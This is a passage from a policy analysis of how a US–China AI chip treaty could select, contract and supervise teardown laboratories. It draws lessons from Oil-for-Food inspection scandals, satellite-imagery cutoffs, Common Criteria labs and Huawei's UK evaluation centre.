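UN rules normally required officials to accept the lowest acceptable bid. For the oil contract, the Swiss company SGS made that bid, asking $1.9 million for six months, while Saybolt asked $2.4 million. The UN's procurement staff recommended SGS twice, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005), but an official in the political affairs department argued for Saybolt. The UN then asked both companies for the names of more inspectors. Saybolt sent the names along with a price cut that nobody had requested, which put its bid $38,124 below SGS's.

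About $132,000 of the cut came from the price of testing the oil's quality. Saybolt said it had lowered this price because it now planned to sell the test results to "interested third parties". The UN committee that reviewed contracts realised that the results belonged to the UN, and Saybolt agreed not to sell them. The UN gave Saybolt the contract even though the reason for the lower price no longer applied.

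A teardown firm could be similarly tempted to add treaty chips to its library. If one firm offers to charge much less than its competitors for analysing treaty samples, the treaty body should find out what else the firm expects to gain from the samples.

For the goods contract, the French company Bureau Veritas bid $4.3 million and Lloyd's bid $5.4 million. Senior UN officials thought choosing Bureau Veritas would cause "significant political problems", because a French bank already held the programme's account and a French national was one of the oil overseers. Lloyd's got the contract. The Independent quotes Volcker's finding that the selection of all three main contractors, including the bank, "did not conform to established financial and competitive bidding rules".

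There may be good reasons for a chip treaty to spread contracts among countries. The UN's rules allowed officials to pass over the lowest bidder if they explained in writing why this served the organisation's interests. But considering nationality only after the bids are opened is unfair to companies and weakens confidence in the result. If nationality will count, the drafters should write that into the treaty in advance.

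When the UN reopened the goods contract in 1998, Cotecna won it on price, charging $499 per inspector per day, while Lloyd's had been charging $770. The officials who chose Cotecna did not know that it employed Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Second Interim Report* (2005) found no evidence that Kofi Annan took part in the decision.

A newspaper reported Cotecna's connection to Kojo Annan in January 1999, and the UN spent one day looking into it. Cotecna continued to pay him until 2004 and hid the payments by sending them through other companies. The UN repeatedly renewed Cotecna's contract without asking about these payments or about a Swiss investigation of the company's chief executive over alleged payments for the benefit of Pakistan's former prime minister Benazir Bhutto. Volcker thought a proper inquiry would have made renewal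 unlikely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Annan Given Mixed Review*.

Checking who owned Cotecna would not have exposed this problem, because Cotecna was openly a family business. The treaty body needs to know whom a laboratory pays as well as who owns it, including any payments to consultants and to relatives of the treaty body's officials, and it should ask again before every contract renewal.

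### A bribe, a favour and a bank with two loyalties

In 2001, Iraq's oil ministry twice bribed Saybolt's supervising inspector at a Gulf terminal to let the tanker *Essex* load more oil than its UN contract allowed. The Independent Inquiry Committee had no evidence that anyone else at Saybolt was involved. Taking a bribe might be less risky for a chip analyst, because other inspectors can remeasure a tanker's cargo when it docks but can't reassemble a delayered die.

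At a meeting in Baghdad in December 1999, a Saybolt executive recommended one of Saybolt's private clients, the Dutch company Petroplus, to Iraq's oil minister as an oil buyer. Iraq then allotted Petroplus 1.5 million barrels, and more later. The executive did not admit raising the matter with the minister until investigators showed him an Iraqi list with his name on it.

The committee found no evidence that he made money or that Saybolt's inspections suffered. It still called this a serious conflict of interest, because he owed a favour to the government his company was inspecting. A teardown firm's executive would create the same conflict by asking the inspected state's trade ministry to do a favour for one of the firm's subscribers.

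BNP, the French bank that held the programme's account, had a conflict of interest similar to that of a laboratory with commercial clients, although it was not an inspector. Its contract let it serve oil buyers as well as the UN, and it owed those buyers secrecy. It helped some of them conceal who was financing a purchase. The committee had no evidence that BNP knew illegal surcharges were passing through its accounts, but BNP does not appear to have stopped any of these payments.

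The committee did not find that any of the three inspection companies had systematically failed to do its job. However, it may have missed such failures, because its reviews were limited and Saybolt would not let investigators interview up to ten of its current employees. Saybolt said it had "reached the financial limits of its cooperation", although it had earned more than $31 million from the programme. A laboratory's contract should therefore require it to make its staff and records available to investigators for years after the work ends, and set aside money to pay for this.

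UN auditors also found that Lloyd's had not independently tested some medicines and vaccines, and that the UN had not used its right to approve Saybolt's inspectors. Former inspectors at Lloyd's and Cotecna complained of too few staff and too little independence from the UN office that ran the programme. One told the US Senate that Cotecna was badly managed and trained its inspectors poorly, though he knew of no bribes there.

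### Satellite images and the countries that control them

The IAEA buys commercial satellite images to check governments' declarations, plan inspections and monitor places it can't visit, such as nuclear sites in North Korea, which expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009. The companies supply the images, but the IAEA's own analysts interpret them and the agency draws the conclusions.

A chip treaty could divide the work in the same way. A teardown firm would prepare and photograph the die, and the treaty body's staff would count the arithmetic blocks and decide whether they exceeded the limit. The firm would therefore not make the most contentious judgement. But the treaty body would still depend on the firm more than the IAEA depends on any one satellite company, because the IAEA can often buy another picture of a building from a company in a different country if it doubts the first.

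Satellite companies also have home states. On 7 March 2025, a US agency confirmed that it had "temporarily suspended" Ukraine's access to commercial images bought by the US government, according to AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025). DW reported that the images came from the American company Maxar through a programme called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. Maxar said nothing had changed for its other customers. On 11 March, talks between the United States and Ukraine led to the lifting of restrictions on military aid. Users reported the next day that their access was returning, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

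The US government had bought Maxar's images and stopped sharing them with Ukraine, which required no special legal power over Maxar. Some headlines wrongly said that Maxar had blocked Ukraine. A treaty body that relied on teardown reports from an American or Chinese government subscription could be cut off just as easily, so it should pay for its own subscription.

A direct contract would not remove the risk entirely. US licences for commercial satellites allow the government to restrict imaging for national security. The government can also keep images from others by buying exclusive rights to them. In 2001, it did this with the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan for about the first two months of the war there. A government could similarly block access to a laboratory with two or three suitable microscopes by booking all of their time. The treaty body should reserve enough hours in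 advance that no other customer can outbid it.

### Laboratories that chipmakers already trust with their designs

Makers of chips for bank cards and passports routinely show their designs to private laboratories under the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging how secure a product is. The maker usually hires a commercial laboratory that a national authority has licensed. The laboratory studies the design documents, tests the product and reports to the authority, which decides whether to issue a certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement agree to recognise the certificate, within limits.

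This shows that private laboratories can handle chip designs without selling what they learn to competitors, which is encouraging for a chip treaty. But security chips are much smaller and simpler than AI processors, and their makers want the certificate.

Less encouragingly, members recognise only some of each other's certificates in full. The standard has seven levels of scrutiny, and members recognise certificates at the two lowest, or up to the fourth if the product follows a security specification the members developed together, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. Any other certificate at a higher level counts only as level two abroad. In May 2024, for example, France certified a family of Samsung security chips at level six, but under the arrangement other members are to treat that certificate as level two. Some European countries have a separate agreement that covers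 higher levels. A published text of the Common Criteria arrangement also allows a member to refuse a certificate because of its own national law.

Governments thus accept one another's laboratories most readily for shallow checks, while a chip treaty may need them to accept very deep ones.

CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?*, a page from a users' forum, lists two unfriendly neighbours, India and Pakistan, as members of the arrangement. It does not list China or Russia, which use versions of the same standard in their own domestic laboratories.

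Chinese companies still use the system. The certified products include Huawei database software that the Spanish and Dutch authorities approved. Huawei is evidently willing to let laboratories in NATO countries examine its products when it has chosen the laboratory and a certificate would help sales, but neither condition would hold in a treaty inspection.

The maker also pays the laboratories, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so the national authority reviews their work. Even so, all the laboratories can miss the same flaw. In 2024, the French security company NinjaLab revealed a weakness in security chips from the German company Infineon that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The laboratories had much more information about these chips than a treaty analyst would probably get about an AI processor.

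### Huawei's laboratory in Britain

In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened a laboratory called the Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine its equipment for British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the laboratory and employed its staff, who needed British security clearances. In 2013, a parliamentary committee objected to Huawei's employees checking Huawei's products.

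The British government left Huawei in charge of the centre but set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and outside auditors reviewed the Huawei centre's independence every year.

Drawing on the laboratory's work, the board reported in 2019 that Huawei, the laboratory's owner, had serious defects in its software engineering. The board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks to its national security. This is the best evidence in these cases that strong supervision can overcome an obvious financial conflict of interest.

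The centre also had trouble proving that the source code Huawei supplied for inspection had produced the software running on the network equipment. A laboratory that receives a declared chip layout similarly has to establish that the die matches the layout.

Huawei put up with this scrutiny because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. The arrangement also had to satisfy only one government, which could see the results. Even so, in 2020 Britain ordered mobile operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, largely because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change the chips in its equipment. A chip laboratory could likewise do everything its supervisors asked and still lose its role because of a third country's sanctions.

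### Private checks on exported AI chips

The United States has begun to use private companies, including the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, to check on AI chips it allows abroad. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) discloses that the US Commerce Department approved the firm as the security consultant for part of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. The paper recommends making this kind of outside oversight a regular part of export policy, but warns that the firm has an interest in the idea. It leaves accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability for others to settle. A treaty body should likewise ask teardown firms for technical advice but not let them write the rules for choosing a contractor.

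A wider system of private auditing is still only a proposal. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. Private auditors accredited by the bureau could help by visiting data centres or directing live video tours of them, but no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar warns that a data centre's operator could stage a video tour or fake one with AI, and recommends reserving in-person visits, which are expensive, for high-risk exports.

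These auditors would mostly check where chips are and who uses them, which doesn't require examining the chips under a microscope. Avellar suggests that governments could try out such methods on exports and later use them to monitor international AI agreements. The experience could be useful, but the two jobs are very different politically. The United States sets the conditions for an export, approves the auditor and can block the next shipment. A Saudi university accepts the checks because it wants the chips. China would have no such reason to admit an auditor accredited by the US Commerce Department, and would probably regard one much as it regards TechInsights.

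### Was private ownership to blame?

A public laboratory would have avoided some of these failures, but not most of them:

| What went wrong | Main cause | Could it happen with a public laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Saybolt planned to sell test results | Private ownership | Unlikely |
| A Saybolt executive did a client a favour | Private ownership | Less likely, though a state may favour its own companies |
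| BNP kept its other clients' secrets from the UN | Private ownership, and a contract that allowed it | Yes, if it also serves its own government |
| An inspector took a bribe | Weak supervision | Yes |
| Inspectors did not report smuggling | Weak mandate | Yes |
| The UN kept Cotecna without proper checks | Weak supervision, and concealment by Cotecna | Yes |
| Ukraine lost access to images | Dependence on another government's contract | Yes |

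Corruption also extended beyond the companies. Volcker's committee accused Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the programme, of helping a small trading company obtain Iraqi oil. The company made $1.5 million from the oil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*.

Most of the problems that do come from private ownership arise because the contractor has other customers. A contract can forbid the contractor to sell results, and supervisors with enough time and authority can watch for favours to clients. Britain's oversight board had both, while the UN often had the authority but did not use it.

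Supervising a contractor would be harder under a chip treaty than it was for Britain. The Security Council committee that oversaw Oil-for-Food worked by consensus, so any member could block a decision it disliked. If the veto in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covered the laboratory's contract, the United States or China could protect a bad contractor that suited it or stop the treaty body from renewing a good one.

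## Choosing an arrangement and writing the contract

If the treaty body has only one laboratory, a veto over renewing its contract stops the inspections. Using several laboratories reduces the harm because the others can carry on. Negotiators should therefore decide how many laboratories they want, and who should run them, before they argue about particular candidates.

### Five ways to organise the work

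The simplest arrangement is a contract with one commercial firm. Each side could instead choose its own firm, and the treaty body would send both firms dies from the same lot. The treaty body could also use a network of laboratories like the OPCW's, but with companies as well as national laboratories. It could build an intergovernmental laboratory with its own staff, or the two sides could set up a joint laboratory where their analysts watch each other at every step.

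The ratings in the table are judgements. The times and costs are rough estimates that draw on SemiAnalysis's laboratory in Oregon and the rebuilding projects at the OPCW and the IAEA.

| | One firm | Two firms, one per side | Network | Intergovernmental laboratory | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Good | Uneven until tested | Good once tested | Unproven | Depends on whose staff and tools it borrows |
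| Independence | Weak | Fair, because the biases oppose each other | Fair | Good towards clients, fair towards states | Good |
| Confidentiality | Fair | Weak | Weak, with more places to leak | Good | Weak, because rivals see the circuits |
| Acceptance | Weak | Good if the firms agree | Good | Fair | Very good |
| Time to start | Months | 1–2 years | 2–3 years | 3–6 years | 2–4 years |
| Cost | Lowest | About double | Moderate | Tens of millions of dollars to build, plus staff | Similar, or less inside an existing laboratory |
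| If one state withdraws | Work continues unless the firm's host state leaves | One firm is left | The other laboratories continue | Work continues on a smaller budget, unless the host leaves | Work stops |

Hiring one firm is quick and cheap, but the inspected state has little reason to accept unfavorable findings from it. A single firm could work for a trial or for a treaty among friendly states.

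A finding is more persuasive when two firms with opposite loyalties agree on it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would work similarly as a whole, with the United States and China verifying compliance in parallel and a technical body coordinating them. But the treaty body needs a third laboratory from the start to settle disagreements between the firms.

A joint laboratory deals with suspicion most directly, and Cold War inspections are a partial precedent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The precedent is only partial because those inspectors stood at the gate, while analysts in a joint laboratory would see the other side's circuits.

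Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for data centres, in which both sides control a site in a neutral country and nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe the site's computers in case of a physical attack. In a chip laboratory, a state leaving the treaty could use that right to destroy the evidence against it.

A network looks best for most purposes because it can keep working if it loses a member. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a related arrangement for security chips that would let AI hardware prove how its owners use it. Someone other than the manufacturer would test these chips, ideally an international body, several member states or both. Chips from each production line would go to test sites at random. With only three or four laboratories, random assignment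 would hide little, but it would stop a factory from steering a suspicious lot to a friendly laboratory. The network could also adopt the joint laboratory's best feature by having each side's analysts watch the other's when a result is disputed.

Some proposals would reduce the need for a trusted analyst. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes verification built into AI hardware as especially attractive where no third party has everyone's trust. But it also calls for multilateral audits of that hardware, so somebody would still have to choose the auditors. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids deep inspection of chips by having each side use its own processors to check what a data centre is doing. Such a system might catch forbidden uses of declared chips, but it could not show whether a factory was making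 undeclared ones.

### Should the treaty have its own laboratory?

An intergovernmental laboratory could have legal immunities that a private company can't easily get. No investment fund could sell it, so its archive and methods could last as long as the treaty. Member states without their own laboratory would have equal access to it, instead of having to rely on American or Chinese results. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that neutral third-party authorities can help make a secretive industry more transparent to outsiders.

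Whether past treaties support the idea depends on how many states join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time in bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time. An agreement between just the United States and China would therefore more naturally use each side's own laboratories. For a multilateral AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a purpose-built inspectorate modelled largely on the OPCW.

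The main arguments against an intergovernmental laboratory are that it would cost more, take years to build and struggle to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chip analysts probably earn much less than those engineers, so the gap should be smaller. But few people can delayer a three-nanometre die, and most of them work for the same firms, chipmakers and governments that the laboratory is supposed to be independent of. Hiring ten of them could also cripple a small firm that the treaty body was using until the laboratory opened. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which drives experienced people out, so a chip laboratory should exempt its analysts from any such limit.

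Member states could also put pressure on the laboratory. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the governing council fund the regular budget, and the council can recall the technical body's head. Clients could not put pressure on a laboratory under that person, but the two governments most likely to dislike its findings could.

A sensible compromise is to start with a network and a small central office. The office would keep the reserve dies and reference archive, prepare tests and check the laboratories' images, and could add microscopes later. Based on the history of nuclear treaties, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough authority to close the gaps quickly once governments want to.

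### A selection procedure

The treaty body should do the quick checks first, so that it doesn't spend a year testing a firm that one government will never accept.

1. Define the question. "Is this an AI chip?" is too vague. "How many matrix-multiplying blocks are on the main processor die, and which company made it?" is something a laboratory can answer and a test can score. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* suggests monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging of finished chips as well, which would need questions of their own. The questions will also need regular revision because chip designs change.
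2. Exclude firms that either side has barred. Before dropping a firm, the treaty body should ask the government concerned for a waiver that covers the whole treaty.
3. Check owners and clients, including lenders and anyone about to buy the firm.
4. Check home-state powers. The host government should promise in writing to let samples in, reports out and observers from both sides into the room.
5. Run a proficiency test on chips of the generation the treaty covers, and publish the scores.
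6. Allow each rival state one veto, to use before the appointment and without giving reasons. After that, a state should have to prove a breach of contract to remove a laboratory.
7. Appoint a reserve laboratory, pay it a retainer, and send it some routine samples to keep it in practice.

A government could get around the limit on its veto by putting as many firms as it liked on a sanctions list. The treaty should therefore count any ban that a state refuses to waive as that state's veto, so that each state can bar only one candidate. China could then keep out either TechInsights or SemiAnalysis, but not both.

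Renewal needs a different rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that all the approving states must sign any change to the rules built into the hardware, but a majority can extend the existing rules. This prevents one state from blocking an extension to extract concessions. With only two approvers, however, a majority is both of them, so either could still block it. A treaty led by the United States and China should therefore renew a laboratory's contract automatically unless both object or a panel finds a serious breach.

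### Who remains?

| Candidate | Main difficulty | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | China's ban | Out unless China grants a waiver |
| SemiAnalysis | Short public record and published opinions on Chinese chipmaking | In, if China has used its veto on TechInsights |
| Yole | Owners, clients and French export rules need checking | In, subject to those checks and the test |
| MA-tek, iST and MSSCorps | Ties to Taiwan's chip industry, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan | Probably out |
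| Cellix and Wintech Nano | Unproven on leading AI dies, and exposed to state influence | Possible Chinese nominees, if they pass the test and the United States has not barred them |
| Texplained, Alter Technology France and IMB-CNM | No public work on a comparable chip | Test before considering |
| National laboratories | Little public work | Test before considering |

Nobody has yet run this selection, so no laboratory has passed all seven steps. The most plausible group of three is SemiAnalysis as the American nominee, a Chinese laboratory as the Chinese nominee, and Yole to examine a third die when the other two disagree. China could reasonably object that two of the three come from NATO countries. This group also has no reserve laboratory, so the treaty body should invite laboratories in places such as Singapore to take the first test.

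If China refuses to count its ban on TechInsights as its veto, it can also veto SemiAnalysis. That would leave Yole and a Chinese laboratory, but no third laboratory. A US national laboratory could replace SemiAnalysis if it passed the test, because a Chinese laboratory would examine a matching die.

### What the contract should say

The numbers below are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | Substance |
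|---|---|
| Change of ownership | The laboratory reports any new holder of 5 percent or more within ten days. A new controlling owner needs the treaty body's consent. Bidders may not see treaty records. If a sale goes ahead without consent, the handover begins. |
| Client disclosure | A confidential committee receives the names of all clients above 2 percent of revenue, everyone who commissioned work on a covered chip, and any consultant or official's relative on the payroll. The laboratory updates the list every six months. |
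| Staff vetting | The treaty body approves each analyst after checking past employers, security clearances and links to intelligence agencies. Either side may object, with reasons. |
| Commercial reuse | The treaty body owns every image, measurement and note. The laboratory may not use them in reports or cost models, or to train software. |
| Data location | Images stay on the treaty body's own computers, in a sealed part of the laboratory that the host state has agreed not to enter. |
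| Publication | Only the treaty body publishes findings. The laboratory may write to all member states if the published version misstates its work. |
| Control samples | The laboratory accepts unmarked controls, including false declarations, and does not try to identify them. |
| Liability | The laboratory repeats work affected by an honest error at its own expense. It is fully liable for fraud and deliberate leaks. The treaty body defends it against lawsuits by chipmakers. |
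| Handover | For twelve months after the contract ends, the laboratory finishes open cases and transfers all dies, remains and records. It makes staff available to investigators for five more years, paid from fees that the treaty body has held back. |

The data term conflicts with the treaty body's need for evidence. If all the images stay in one building, the host state could seize them, but sending copies abroad may require export permits and creates another place where they could leak. Cankaya's proposal for data centres offers a partial solution. Confidential data stays in the building, and the only thing sent out is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A laboratory could send the treaty body a hash of each image within minutes of taking the image. Nobody could then edit the image without detection, and the hash would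 reveal nothing about the chip. A hash couldn't replace a lost image, though, so the host's promise not to enter the building would still matter.

A leaked chip design could be worth far more than the laboratory. Unlimited liability for a leak would then bankrupt the laboratory without fully compensating the chipmaker, and it might deter firms from bidding. The member states should therefore set up a compensation fund and recover what they can from the laboratory.

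No contract can stop analysts from remembering what they saw. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar problem with people who would assess secret AI systems and might have to accept temporary limits on travel. They suggest giving these assessors the most sensitive material early in their tenure and less sensitive work later. Chip analysts could likewise spend their last year on older chips, so that their knowledge is partly out of date when they return to commercial work.

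The contract should also require analysts to report anything suspicious they notice, even if it lies outside the question they were asked, a duty the UN's inspectors in Iraq did not have.

### A year of samples and one disagreement

Suppose the treaty body collects 200 dies a year in 25 lots of eight. Two dies from each lot go to each of the American nominee, the Chinese nominee, the inspected state and the reserve. If the two nominated laboratories each charge an assumed $100,000 per lot, they would cost $5 million a year in total.

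A sample of 200 dies is small. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of sampling one finished device in 1,000, which would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. At that rate, 200 dies would cover only 200,000 chips, a small fraction of Huawei's estimated stockpile of TSMC dies.

The treaty body would therefore have to choose its lots carefully. Ilhan and colleagues recommend the strongest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring the power use of most devices automatically and sending a very small share for a full forensic examination. Its examples include small control chips in a drone, so somebody would have to show that the method works on AI processors.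 The treaty body should still choose some lots at random, in case a cheat learns to pass the screening.

Suppose a Chinese factory declares a processor with 100 arithmetic blocks. The American nominee counts 140 and the Chinese nominee counts 100. Cankaya argues that rivals should agree beforehand on a procedure for attributing such a mismatch to either technical error or malice, but leaves the details open. One possible version follows, and all the times are assumptions.

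| Step | Who decides | What they examine | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis | Each laboratory separately | Its own two dies | 8 weeks, including transport |
| Check of the records | The treaty body's technical staff | Photographs of the whole dies, original images and counting rules | 1 week |
| Shared measurement | Both laboratories, watching each other | What remains of their four dies | 2 weeks |
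| Third examination | Yole | One reserve die, with observers from both sides | 6 weeks |
| Reply | The inspected state | Its own two dies and all the evidence | 2 weeks |
| Finding | A panel of three, by majority | No new samples | 2 weeks |

The whole case takes 21 weeks, 13 of them because of the dispute. Many disputes would end sooner, for example if the check of the records showed that one laboratory had counted each block as two halves. Nobody disputes the manufacturing process, so Yole can skip the cross-section and needs only one reserve die. The other stays sealed in case Yole spoils the first. Baker and colleagues' idea of working on many layers at once could shorten Yole's six weeks, but only if the treaty body had kept more than two dies in reserve.

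Each side names one panel member, and both agree on the chair before the treaty takes effect. The panel decides what the chip is, and its finding goes to every member state without a vote. The governing council decides only how to respond to the finding. If the council could vote on the finding, China could use the veto in Scher and colleagues' draft to reject a count of arithmetic blocks. The steps should also start automatically. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have historically not used their right to demand special inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

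Suppose Yole also counts 140. The Chinese nominee's images help explain its mistake. If they show 140 blocks, the analysts miscounted or misreported. If they show 100, the laboratory may have received or substituted a different die. The treaty body should then compare the images with the photographs that inspectors took when they sealed the samples. If the photographs match the die in the images, the lot contained two designs, and the factory has to explain why.

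A single error should not end a laboratory's contract. If each laboratory tests 25 lots a year and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean lots, and their errors are independent, they will disagree about once a year even if nobody cheats. Cankaya suggests, for a different part of the system, that the parties agree on a tolerable rate of faults and become suspicious only above it. Here, the limit could be two errors per laboratory per year. An honest laboratory would exceed that limit in only about 1.3 percent of years, so a third error would justify suspending it and calling in the reserve.

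If Yole counts 120, or can't reach a conclusion, the panel should call the case unresolved and send inspectors back for a new lot. The new lot would show what the factory is making now, not what it made five months earlier. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a cheat gains from delay even if it eventually loses the case. The treaty body should therefore seal the rest of the disputed lot until the panel reports, but let the factory keep working.

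### Smaller jobs for teardown firms

A firm that can't analyse treaty samples could still help the laboratories that do, most obviously by training their staff. New analysts need practice on recent dies, which teardown firms handle constantly. Different firms should train different laboratories, because if TechInsights trained them all, they might all miss the same things, and a second laboratory's analysis would be a weaker check on the first. An American firm might also need an export licence to teach Chinese analysts about the newest transistors.

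Firms could also sell methods and equipment, such as preparation recipes or software that extracts circuits from images. The treaty body should hold permanent licences, so that it can keep using the software if the firm is sold or a new sanction takes effect. Each laboratory should be able to inspect the code, and at least two laboratories should use different programs.

A firm could also make test samples, for example by preparing difficult but realistic dies, writing false declarations, or predicting which errors an inexperienced analyst would make. It could not then take that test itself or work for a laboratory that was about to take it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests rewarding outside teams, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to compromise chip production. The treaty body could also pay a teardown firm to try to get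 a swapped die past the body's seals and photographs.

TechInsights may be most useful doing what it already does, analysing chips bought on the open market. China's ban has done little to hinder this work. The treaty body could subscribe to the firm's reports and treat them as leads. If TechInsights reported that a processor on sale had too many arithmetic blocks, inspectors would collect dies from the factory themselves and send them to the approved laboratories. China could dismiss TechInsights' report, but it would still have to answer the results from a laboratory it had chosen itself.
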